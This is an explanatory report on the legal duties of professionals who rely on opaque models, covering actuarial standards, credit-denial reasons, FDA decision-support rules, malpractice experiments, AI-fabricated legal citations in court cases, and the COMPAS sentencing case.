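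This approach suits closed models because a bank can judge what a system is allowed to do without knowing how it works. It can cap the payments an agent makes, or have an employee approve each one. But the framework creates no enforceable requirements either. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems, with testing adapted to models that third parties supply or continuously update.

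### Actuaries who rely on someone else's model

Actuaries calculate the cost of uncertain future events, such as insurance claims and pensions. Their American standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, Modeling*, gives more direct guidance to a professional who cannot see inside a model. It grew out of work on earthquake and hurricane models, which actuaries used but other specialists built.

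Section 3.4 covers an actuary who relies on another person's model and has limited ability to obtain information about it or to understand its workings. She should disclose the extent of her reliance. She should also make a reasonable attempt at a basic understanding of:

- the purpose for which the developer originally intended the model
- its general operation
- its major sensitivities and dependencies
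- its key strengths and limitations.

Section 3.5 lets her rely on experts in the fields behind the model, again with disclosure. When deciding how much to rely on them, she may consider whether their expertise is in the right field, whether other experts have reviewed the model and disagreed about it, and whether the underlying science is likely to produce models useful for her purpose. She may also consider whether the model has been certified under an industry or regulatory standard, such as the one Florida's commission applies to hurricane models.

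An actuary who prices home insurance might use a vendor's model that estimates each house's yearly hail damage. The vendor provides a manual but keeps the formula and training data secret. According to the manual, the model combines aerial photographs, the age of the roof and local hail records, and the vendor built it to forecast claims across whole portfolios. The actuary therefore already has a reason to be cautious about using it to price individual houses.

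She then tests how the model responds to changes in its inputs. When she changes only the age of one roof from 5 to 15 years, the predicted damage rises from $200 to $320, but at 25 years it drops to $260. Older roofs should not normally be cheaper to insure, so she asks the vendor about the drop.

She also runs the model on 20,000 houses from an earlier year. It predicts $5 million in claims, about 4 per cent below the actual total of $5.2 million. The whole error comes from 2,000 houses with tile roofs, for which the model predicted $400,000 and owners claimed $600,000. After checking that the year was not unusual, she could raise the predictions for tile roofs by half. In her report, she would describe this adjustment and disclose that she relied on the vendor for the basic estimates and could not examine the formula or the training data.

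The drop at 25 years is harder to deal with. Suppose the vendor says its method is confidential. Section 3.4 allows her to rely on a model she cannot fully understand, but she now knows about a specific result that looks wrong. Under other parts of the standard, she should understand important known weaknesses, validate the output and take reasonable steps against model risk. Disclosing that the formula is secret would not address that result. She might refuse to apply the discount to older roofs, or compare the result with a second model's.

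The standard does not make disclosure a defence against a negligence claim. Following the standard should still help an actuary, because a court can use it to decide what a competent actuary would have done, and her report shows how she followed it. An actuary who ran no tests and wrote "we relied on the vendor" would have disclosed her reliance but not followed the rest of the section.

### Reasons for refusing credit

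A lender that turns down a loan application has a stricter duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must state the principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, a lender using a scoring system must disclose the factors that actually lowered the score, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan.

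The commentary describes a way to find those factors, which is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed. Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 200 points, and applicants who just pass average 40 points for time in their job, 60 for length of credit history and 100 for existing debt. A rejected applicant gets 38, 35 and 107, for a total of 180. She is 25 points below the average on credit history and only 2 below on time in her job, so the lender should name the short credit history.

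Many machine-learning models do not add up separate points in this way, so the effect of a short credit history may depend on the applicant's income, debts and dozens of other inputs. A vendor can calculate approximate reasons afterwards and send them with each score, but different methods can identify different factors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, warned lenders in a 2022 circular that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. It also noted that a lender may be unable to validate approximate explanations of a less interpretable model. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest item on the regulation's sample form is not enough if that item is not the real reason.

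These circulars are guidance that the Bureau can withdraw, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, including liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, but it did not propose removing this duty. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's November 2026 framework also starts from the position that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, even though an opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain.

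The Act's good-faith reliance defence covers a lender that followed the Bureau's official rules and interpretations. It does not mention vendors. A lender that sent applicants false reasons supplied by a vendor might try Regulation B's separate exception for inadvertent errors, which include computer malfunctions. The lender would have to show that the error was unintentional and that it maintained procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. A software fault that swapped two reason codes could qualify. The argument is much weaker if the software worked as designed but its method produced misleading reasons.

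A lender can check the reason given for a refusal without seeing the vendor's code. If the reason is "too many recent credit applications", the lender can run the same file with fewer applications, provided its licence allows such tests. If the score hardly changes, the reason may be wrong. This is only a partial check, because inputs can affect the score in combination, but a lender that has never tried it will struggle to show that it had reasonable procedures.

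### Investment advisers and untested models

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment advisers, has acted against firms that promised clients a working model without making sure they had one. In 2018 Aegon USA Investment Management and three affiliates in the Transamerica group agreed to pay $97.6 million over funds and strategies they had marketed as run by quantitative models. According to the SEC, an inexperienced junior analyst had built the models with many errors, and the firms had not confirmed that the models worked as intended. When the firms discovered the errors, they stopped using the models without telling investors why.

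Aegon could open its own models, so its case is about neglect. The SEC's cases over F-Squared Investments are closer to the problem of a closed vendor model. F-Squared sold an investment strategy called AlphaSector, which used an algorithm to decide when to move in and out of parts of the stock market. It advertised seven years of results as real, although the algorithm had not existed in those years. The figures came from applying the algorithm to old market data, and a calculation error had inflated them by about 350 per cent. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million in 2014.

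Two years later the SEC fined 13 other advisory firms between $100,000 and $500,000 each for repeating F-Squared's claims to their own clients. It found that the firms had passed on the advertised record without obtaining enough documents to substantiate it, but did not accuse them of inventing the figures.

These advisers could have checked the vendor's claims without seeing the algorithm, by asking for account statements showing that real clients had earned the advertised returns. A lack of statements would have been a red flag. Their honest belief in the vendor did not protect them, partly because the SEC can prove some violations of the advisers' statute without showing intent to deceive. An adviser who told clients that the record was the vendor's and that nobody had verified it would have avoided the false claim, but would still have owed them a duty of care in recommending the product.

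### Valuers and automated valuations

Automated valuation models estimate a property's price from past sales and other data. Valuers' professional bodies let them use these models but do not let a model replace the valuer. Under the International Valuation Standards in force since January 2025, no model can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgment, so the software's figure alone does not comply even if it is accurate.

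Under an advisory opinion from their standards board, American appraisers are expected to have a basic understanding of how a model works, use it properly, and decide whether the model and its data suit the assignment and whether its output is credible. They do not have to know the algorithm or explain its mathematics. An appraiser valuing a suburban house could compare the model's estimates with recent sales nearby. If she were valuing a converted lighthouse, she would have few sales to compare, and a good average record would be little evidence that the model's estimate was accurate.

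The London-based Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has gone further with a standard on AI that took effect on 9 March 2026. It applies when AI materially affects a surveying service. Surveyors must assess in writing whether they can rely on an output, and tell clients in writing beforehand when and for what purpose they will use AI. Firms must investigate a system before adopting it and keep a register of its risks. They may check random samples of outputs produced automatically in large numbers.

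A surveyor who follows the RICS standard will have a record of the doubts she had about a model when she used it, which could help or hurt her in a later negligence claim. A note that the model had few recent sales for the area supports her if she lowered her confidence in its figure accordingly, but the client's lawyer will use the note against her if she used the figure unchanged.

Lenders that use these models without an appraiser have separate duties. In 2024, six American agencies adopted a rule, effective October 2025, that requires mortgage lenders to have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent manipulation of data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with discrimination law. The agencies let lenders design the controls. A lender can meet most of these requirements by testing a closed model's results, but may need the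 vendor's help to find out whether someone has manipulated the model's data.

### Required understanding and disclosed ignorance

Of the financial rules, the credit-refusal rule most clearly requires understanding. The lender must know why it refused a particular applicant, and cannot disclose that the model is secret instead of giving a reason. American appraisers, and valuers working under the international standards, must also understand something about the model, but only whether it suits the property, which they can learn through tests and local knowledge. Neither group has to be able to reconstruct an individual estimate.

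ASOP 56 allows an actuary to use a model they do not fully understand, provided they have made a reasonable attempt to understand it and disclose what they still do not know. SR 26-2 is similar in that it allows a bank to validate a vendor's model without its code, data or methodology, but it does not require the bank to disclose these gaps to outsiders. The bank may record them in its own files, where an examiner could find them but a borrower could not.

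Disclosure helps only the people who receive it and can act on it. The hail actuary's employer can read her report, demand more information from the vendor or buy another model. The family with the tile roof sees only the premium. A rejected borrower is in a better position than the family because the law entitles her to a reason she can dispute, and the lender must give one even if its vendor will not explain the model.

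## When is a clinician liable for following a model?

A lender must give a rejected applicant reasons even if its model was right. Malpractice claims work differently, because a patient can win one only if the clinician's negligence injured her. If the model gave advice, there are four possibilities:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was correct | Usually no injury and no claim. If the treatment goes badly anyway, the patient can still argue that it was unreasonable. | The patient may suffer harm. The clinician is liable if a competent colleague would have accepted the advice. |
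| Advice was incorrect | The patient may suffer harm. The clinician is liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the error or checked further. | Usually no injury and no claim. |

The clinician does not know which row applies to her case when she decides. A court should judge her on the information available at the time, so a wrong decision is not necessarily negligent.

A clinician can usually tell whether a model's advice matches ordinary practice. She can easily defend giving the normal dose of a chemotherapy drug when the model recommends it, and would need a reason to give a different one. If the model recommends twice the normal dose, she needs a reason to follow it, and will struggle to supply one if the model's output doesn't include one.

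Advice can also be partly right. The sepsis alert that Adam Hart resisted may have been correct, but the fluids that normally follow were dangerous for a patient on dialysis. The physician took the alert seriously but ordered dopamine instead of fluids, which would be easier to defend than ignoring the alert.

A careless decision does not create liability if it made no difference to the patient. If a nurse dismisses a correct alert without looking at the patient, but a doctor starts antibiotics five minutes later anyway, the patient will struggle to prove that the nurse's decision caused any harm.

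### Reports from colleagues and laboratories

Doctors relied on work they could not check long before they had AI. A family doctor who receives a radiologist's report that a chest scan is clear does not normally have to reread the scan. The radiologist is a licensed specialist who owes the patient a duty of care, and the family doctor can call with questions. She should call if the report contains a red flag, such as a description of a healthy left lung in a patient who had that lung removed years ago.

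A laboratory analyser is a closer analogy for a closed model. Few doctors could explain how an analyser turns a blood sample into a potassium level, yet they act on the number every day. They can do so because the laboratory checks the analyser against samples of known concentration, and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test. Doctors can therefore reasonably rely on a machine without understanding how it works if someone has validated it and they can check a surprising result.

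A prediction is harder to check than a measurement. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a hypothetical sepsis tool that scans 60 factors in a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25 per cent. If the tool is accurate, three out of four patients with a score of exactly 25 per cent will not develop sepsis. A nurse cannot find out whether 25 per cent was the right figure for one patient by repeating a test or by seeing whether that patient develops sepsis.

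The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already treats some software outputs much like a colleague's report. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on programs that advise clinicians, classes radiology reports, laboratory results and summaries of findings from legally marketed image-analysis software as medical information. The FDA uses this classification to decide which programs to regulate. It does not establish that a doctor who trusted such a finding took reasonable care, and the software owes the patient no duty. A family doctor can rely on a radiologist who signs a report based on a model's finding, but the radiologist has no colleague to rely on for that finding.

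### What courts and mock jurors have decided

Courts have decided few cases about injuries from medical AI, so researchers have also studied cases about older software. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and Neel Guha analysed more than 800 tort cases involving AI and conventional software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford's Scope blog. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), they called the signals from the case law "somewhat faint". But Mello told Stanford Health Policy, in *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, that ordinary software had caused enough injuries to suggest how courts would approach AI.

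The older cases may be a poor guide to closed models. If a drug database lists the wrong dose, a lawyer can find the error and show that the doctor followed it. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* notes that opaque AI makes it harder to establish whether the tool, the clinician's use of it, or both caused the injury. Most malpractice disputes also settle out of court, and their terms rarely become public.

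Clinicians who avoid AI may eventually face legal risk too. Stanford HAI (2024), summarising Mello and Guha's work, notes that older decision-support software has helped hospitals prevent injuries, so courts could come to see failing to adopt new tools as harmful.

Mock-juror experiments provide more direct evidence of how ordinary people might judge clinicians who use AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who gave more than 1,300 people two hypothetical cases in which a patient sued a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. One case involved a stroke patient with bleeding in the brain. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

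In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. That share was 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75 per cent when the AI had found it. A radiologist who agreed with a wrong model was therefore no worse off than one who made the same mistake alone, but one who overrode a correct model was much worse off.

The radiologist fared better when participants learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it marks as clear that do contain an abnormality. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, one-third of participants who were told the rate sided with the patient, compared with half of those who were not told it. A hospital that has never measured its model's error rate cannot offer jurors that evidence, unless the developer has published a reliable figure.

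*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment by the same research group, which changed only the radiologist's working method. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding on a brain scan, although the AI had correctly flagged it. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding, and suffered permanent brain damage. The radiologist had read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it.

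Of the 142 participants who read about a single reading, 106 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. Of the 140 who read about two readings, 74 (52.9 per cent) did so. The error and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Reading every scan twice also takes time.

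Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have many incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and further tests. His concern is plausible, but both experiments involved missed abnormalities, so neither tested what happens when a clinician follows a false alarm. In the stroke case, a false alarm could lead a doctor to withhold t-PA from a patient who needed it, and jurors might judge that doctor harshly too.

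An experiment on cancer treatment did cover following unusual advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's usual AI system about a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient suffered harm in every version. The researchers assigned each participant one version and asked whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. They collected the answers in 2023 and 2024, and the average ratings were:

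| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The researchers included German physicians because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. All three groups thought less of doctors who rejected standard advice than of those who accepted it. The researchers concluded that participants found accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally reasonable. The American results support this, as they are compatible with only a small advantage for accepting the advice, of up to about 0.36 points. The results for German physicians are less conclusive because they are compatible with an advantage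 of up to about 0.67 points, nearly as large as the 0.72-point gap for standard advice.

These ratings are also not verdicts. Every group's average was above the midpoint of the scale, even for doctors who rejected standard advice, and all the ratings come from one scenario about a drug dose.

The experiment repeated one that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer published in 2021. They asked 2,000 US adults to judge one of the same four situations, Health Imaging reported, and found the same pattern. Their study responded to Price, Gerke and Cohen, who warned in 2019 that malpractice law might discourage doctors from following AI advice that departed from standard care. The experiments suggest that jurors are more tolerant of doctors who follow such advice than Price and colleagues feared, though a judge could still find that a doctor had no adequate reason to follow it.

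Jurors may also blame the user because they cannot hold the AI responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), 199 Americans divided fault for accidents involving generative AI. A third assigned some blame to the AI. After learning that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim or the user. The four scenarios, which included a leaked manuscript and lost data, were not malpractice cases, so the result is only suggestive for medicine.

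All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that colleagues would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could be negligent. One also worried about how a written record of accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation would affect liability. A note reading only "AI alert overridden" would help a patient's lawyer, whereas a note that the patient's leukaemia explained the abnormal blood count would give the court a clinical reason for the override.

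### When a warning to the doctor is enough

When a clinician follows a model's bad advice, the learned intermediary doctrine can limit the developer's liability by preventing the patient from suing it for failure to warn. Under this doctrine, a drug or device manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing clinician does not have to warn the patient as well. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, explain that the clinician must then pass on the warning, and that patients enforce this duty through malpractice and informed-consent law.

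Courts justify the doctrine on the grounds that the clinician knows the individual patient. Bexis (2026), a blogger on drug and device litigation, quotes a court as explaining that a manufacturer cannot explain the complexities of the human body through general information, so an informed intermediary has to decide what suits the patient. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* adds that the doctrine also assumes physicians have the specialised knowledge to weigh a drug's risks and benefits.

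These premises are reasonable for an ordinary drug. If the label warns of kidney damage, a doctor understands the danger, can test the patient's kidneys and can prescribe something else. But if the developer of a sepsis model warns that it "may be inaccurate in some patients", the doctor cannot act on the warning because she does not know which patients are affected. A warning that false alarms are twice as common in leukaemia patients would be much more useful. The developer could give that warning without revealing any code, but only if it had tested the model on enough people with leukaemia.

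Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect developers whose models advise clinicians, but they report that scholars doubt whether a physician can be a meaningful intermediary when she cannot see the model's reasoning. Patients could cite section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, which requires a manufacturer to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk by following its warnings. A developer that keeps its model's weaknesses secret arguably puts clinicians in that position. But a direct warning would do little for an unconscious patient whose record a hospital's model is scanning.

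The doctrine failed in an older vaccine case, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). A baby developed polio after receiving an oral vaccine at a public clinic in Texas. No doctor had weighed her individual risks, so the manufacturer could not count on one to act on its warning. A lawyer might compare this with Melissa Beebe's hospital, where the protocol required nurses to act on every sepsis alert. The comparison is imperfect because a physician there could approve an exception, but it is stronger if nobody really reviews the alerts.

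The learned intermediary doctrine covers only warnings, so a patient can still argue that a model's design was defective. In 2025 a federal court let a design-defect claim proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, holding that a chatbot can be a product, but the parties settled before any appeal. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025), Tschider warns that patients are more likely to go uncompensated if courts defer to the FDA's decisions and to physicians' expertise. A patient could lose her suit against her doctor, who had no way to detect the model's error, and then her suit against the developer because it had warned the doctor.

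### Software that the FDA leaves to clinicians

Congress also assumed that clinicians could review a model's advice when it exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
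2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

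A program that matches a patient's diagnosis with published treatment guidelines can meet all four criteria, but one that looks for tumours on a scan fails the first, however clearly it explains its findings.

The fourth criterion matters most for closed models. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that developers disclose four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
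- the information it needs about the patient, why that information matters and how good it has to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The FDA expects developers to explain their software adequately even if it is complex or proprietary. But it does not ask for the code or weights, and developers may use another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis of the recommendation. A closed model could therefore qualify if its developer explained enough about it.

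One of the FDA's examples shows how much explanation it expects. A program reads a patient's records, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and tells doctors what it is for. The program still fails because the developer does not adequately disclose which information it uses, whether the validation cases were independent of the training cases, or which factors influenced the recommendation. A doctor therefore cannot tell whether the results apply to her patients, such as those with dense breast tissue.

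The FDA's view is that software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It therefore regulates programs that raise an alarm for sepsis or stroke as medical devices, even if they list reasons beside the alarm.

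The FDA's 2026 guidance is less strict about software that recommends a single course of action. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes from the 2022 version. The FDA still considers a single specific recommendation to fall outside the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it would not enforce them for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

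The FDA also moved most of its discussion of urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, as the National Law Review explains. This change makes little difference to a sepsis alarm, which remains a regulated device.

An exemption from device regulation is not a defence to malpractice. It may even weaken a doctor's defence, because exempt software is supposed to come with enough information for her to review its advice. If she followed a recommendation based on studies that had excluded patients like hers, the patient's lawyer could ask why she had not read the developer's description. The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let her do, so it can apply even if she had 30 other patients to see that day and no time to review the advice.

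A nurse responding to a sepsis alarm can argue that the FDA does not expect anyone to review the reasons for it in time. That helps explain why she did not investigate the algorithm, but it would not excuse her for ignoring signs she could see in the patient.

### Reasonable efforts to find discrimination

A separate federal rule covers patient care decision support tools, which include AI, simple calculators and paper flowcharts used in clinical decisions. The rule, 45 CFR 92.210 as published in the eCFR (the unofficial online edition of federal regulations), bans hospitals and other healthcare organisations from discriminating through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Organisations must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

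The rule remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity, but the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include section 92.210. It is less clear how actively the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will enforce the rule. Around the time the duties took effect in May 2025, the American College of Radiology observed that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions harder to determine.

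In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), the HHS Office for Civil Rights suggested that reasonable efforts might include reading published research about a tool, consulting a registry of AI systems or asking the vendor which inputs the tool uses. The office would consider the organisation's size and resources, the information available, and whether the organisation had used the tool as the developer intended and had a process for evaluating tools. It would expect more from a large hospital with its own IT department than from a small practice.

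If the vendor will not disclose the inputs, the office suggests testing whether the output changes with a patient's race or another protected characteristic. For example, a 2009 formula for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Suppose a hospital refers patients for a transplant only when the result is 20 or lower, and a patient's result is 18 without the adjustment and 20.9 with it. The hospital would refer her if staff recorded her as non-Black but not if they recorded her as Black. It can discover this by changing one entry, without seeing the formula, and can switch to a newer version that does not use race.

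Such a test is less conclusive for a complex model, in which race might affect the score only in combination with other inputs. The model might also use a postcode that is closely correlated with race. The duty to identify tools covers inputs that measure race. A postcode arguably does not measure race, but the general ban could still apply if using the model led to discrimination. A hospital that receives only alerts cannot run the test unless the vendor lets it enter test records.

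A hospital that asked the vendor, tested what it could and recorded the results would have good evidence of reasonable efforts, even if it missed a hidden problem. Its case would be weak if it accepted the vendor's refusal to answer and did nothing more, especially if published research had already criticised the tool. The rule places these duties on the organisations that use the tools, so the hospital has to comply whether or not the vendor cooperates. The Office for Civil Rights suggests that hospitals could adopt a policy of preferring vendors that disclose their tools' inputs, but a hospital can do this only if such a vendor sells a suitable tool.

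## What must lawyers and courts check before relying on software?

A hospital that cannot learn a model's inputs has to test the model indirectly, but a lawyer can check a chatbot's case citation by looking up the case. Courts have accepted very few excuses from lawyers who don't.

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The test is objective. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 wanted to eliminate what it called the "empty-head pure-heart" justification, offered by a lawyer who sincerely believes a hopeless argument because she never looked into it.

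What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on what the lawyer is relying on. A lawyer with a deadline tomorrow may have to accept her client's account of a car accident, because the client was there. She has no such reason to accept anyone's account of a published judgment, which she can read herself.

Rule 11 also contains a safe harbour. An opponent who wants the court to punish a lawyer must first send her the motion and give her 21 days to withdraw the faulty filing. This helps a lawyer who made an honest mistake, but the court can also act on its own without waiting 21 days.

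### The American Bar Association's advice on AI

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. It is advisory, since each state sets its own rules for lawyers. Under the duty of competence, a lawyer must reasonably understand what her AI tool can and cannot do, or consult someone who does, but she need not become an expert on AI. How much of the tool's output she must check depends on the tool and the task.

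The opinion gives the example of a tool that summarises many long contracts. The lawyer may read some of the contracts herself, compare them with the summaries and, if the summaries are accurate, rely on the tool for the rest. She may also need to check less if the tool was built for legal work and her experience gives her good reason to trust it.

The opinion does not spell out the limits of sampling. If a lawyer checks 50 summaries out of 1,000 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, or 60 contracts. That may be tolerable when she is estimating how many leases have a renewal clause, but not when one missed clause could stop a merger.

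The firm's managing lawyers must set clear policies on the use of AI, and its supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts, including training, to ensure that lawyers and other staff follow them. Under the opinion, lawyers should review AI output, including the citations, and correct any errors before submitting it to a court.

### Why a reputable product has not been an excuse

The opinion's allowance for specialised legal tools has not helped lawyers who filed false citations. *From Enhancement to Dependency* (National Law Review, 2025) notes that lawyers have submitted invented citations even when using Westlaw Precision, a product designed for legal research.

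In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer prepared an outline with Google Gemini and two legal research tools, Westlaw Precision and CoCounsel. He sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI had produced its contents. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing disputes about evidence in the case, asked about the two nonexistent cases. The lawyers removed them and filed a corrected brief that still contained other AI errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,100. He found that nobody at either firm had checked the research, and that the first lawyer should have told his colleagues where it came from. It is unclear which tool produced the nonexistent cases, but the lawyers had a duty to check every case regardless of its source.

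In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal said that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it, whatever its source. The lawyer in that case had written his appeal briefs, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and then checked the result for errors with other AI programs. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated and fined him $10,000.

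England's High Court took much the same position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covered two cases. In one, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man, one of them under the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She denied using AI to prepare the document, and the court found no coherent explanation for the citations. It held that she could have checked them on the National Archives' free website or in her Inn of Court's library, so her lack of paid subscriptions was only marginal mitigation.

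Forey's instructing solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, ran an overstretched charity and relied on specialist barristers to get their citations right. The court mainly criticised how he responded when the other side wrote that it could not find the cases. He asked Forey for copies, did not get them, and then approved a reply she had drafted that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The other side's letter was a clear warning, and the court referred him to his regulator. It found no fault with the paralegal who had acted on his instructions.

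In the other case, a client suing for £89.4 million had done his own legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, copied it into a witness statement. The two men's statements and their letters to the court contained 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. One invented judgment was attributed to the judge handling the case. The High Court of Justice held that a lawyer may not rely on a lay client for the accuracy of legal citations.

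Hussain avoided contempt proceedings because the court accepted that he had not realised the cases were fake. Contempt of court requires knowledge that the material is false, or the lack of an honest belief that it is true. He was still referred to his regulator.

A tax tribunal had suggested asking a chatbot not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court did not think this would materially reduce the risk, and said the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source.

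### Why citations are a special case

Checking a citation takes little time. A lawyer with 30 citations who spends five minutes on each needs two and a half hours to confirm that the cases exist and contain the quoted words. Deciding whether each case supports her argument takes longer, but her client is paying her to do that. The benefit is large because a false citation can mislead the judge, and the other side has to spend time exposing it.

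Nobody can look up a defendant's true risk of reoffending or a patient's true risk of sepsis, so the strict rule for citations is a poor fit for professionals who use predictive software. It would still be reasonable to require the checks they can make, such as confirming that the program used the right person's record.

Lawyers and litigants keep filing false citations, although checking them takes little effort. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* cites a database that had recorded 979 cases involving AI hallucinations by 1 March 2026. Haber warns that invented precedents may spread into legal databases and court opinions, where later readers would have more reason to trust them. A trial court in Georgia had already signed a divorce order that relied on non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge evidently did not look the cases up. The state's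 Court of Appeals set the order aside in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025).

A client who replaces her lawyer with a chatbot may lose a reliance defence. In California, a person accused of bringing a malicious lawsuit can defend herself by showing that she told her lawyer all the facts and followed the lawyer's advice in good faith. Brown (2026), in *Who's liable when ChatGPT gives bad legal advice?*, argues that she cannot use this defence if the advice came from AI, because no attorney gave it. This conclusion fits how courts have stated the defence, and it does not depend on how accurate the chatbot was.

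### Risk scores with written warnings

Judges also use software that they cannot examine. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's developer, Northpointe, treated its method of weighing factors as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had calculated his scores.

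The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the public records and questionnaire answers that went into the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required sentencing reports that contain them to include written warnings that:

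- the developer's claim of trade secrecy prevents disclosure of how the program weighs factors
- the scores are based on group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin
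- the program was developed to help the prison and probation authorities, and not for sentencing.

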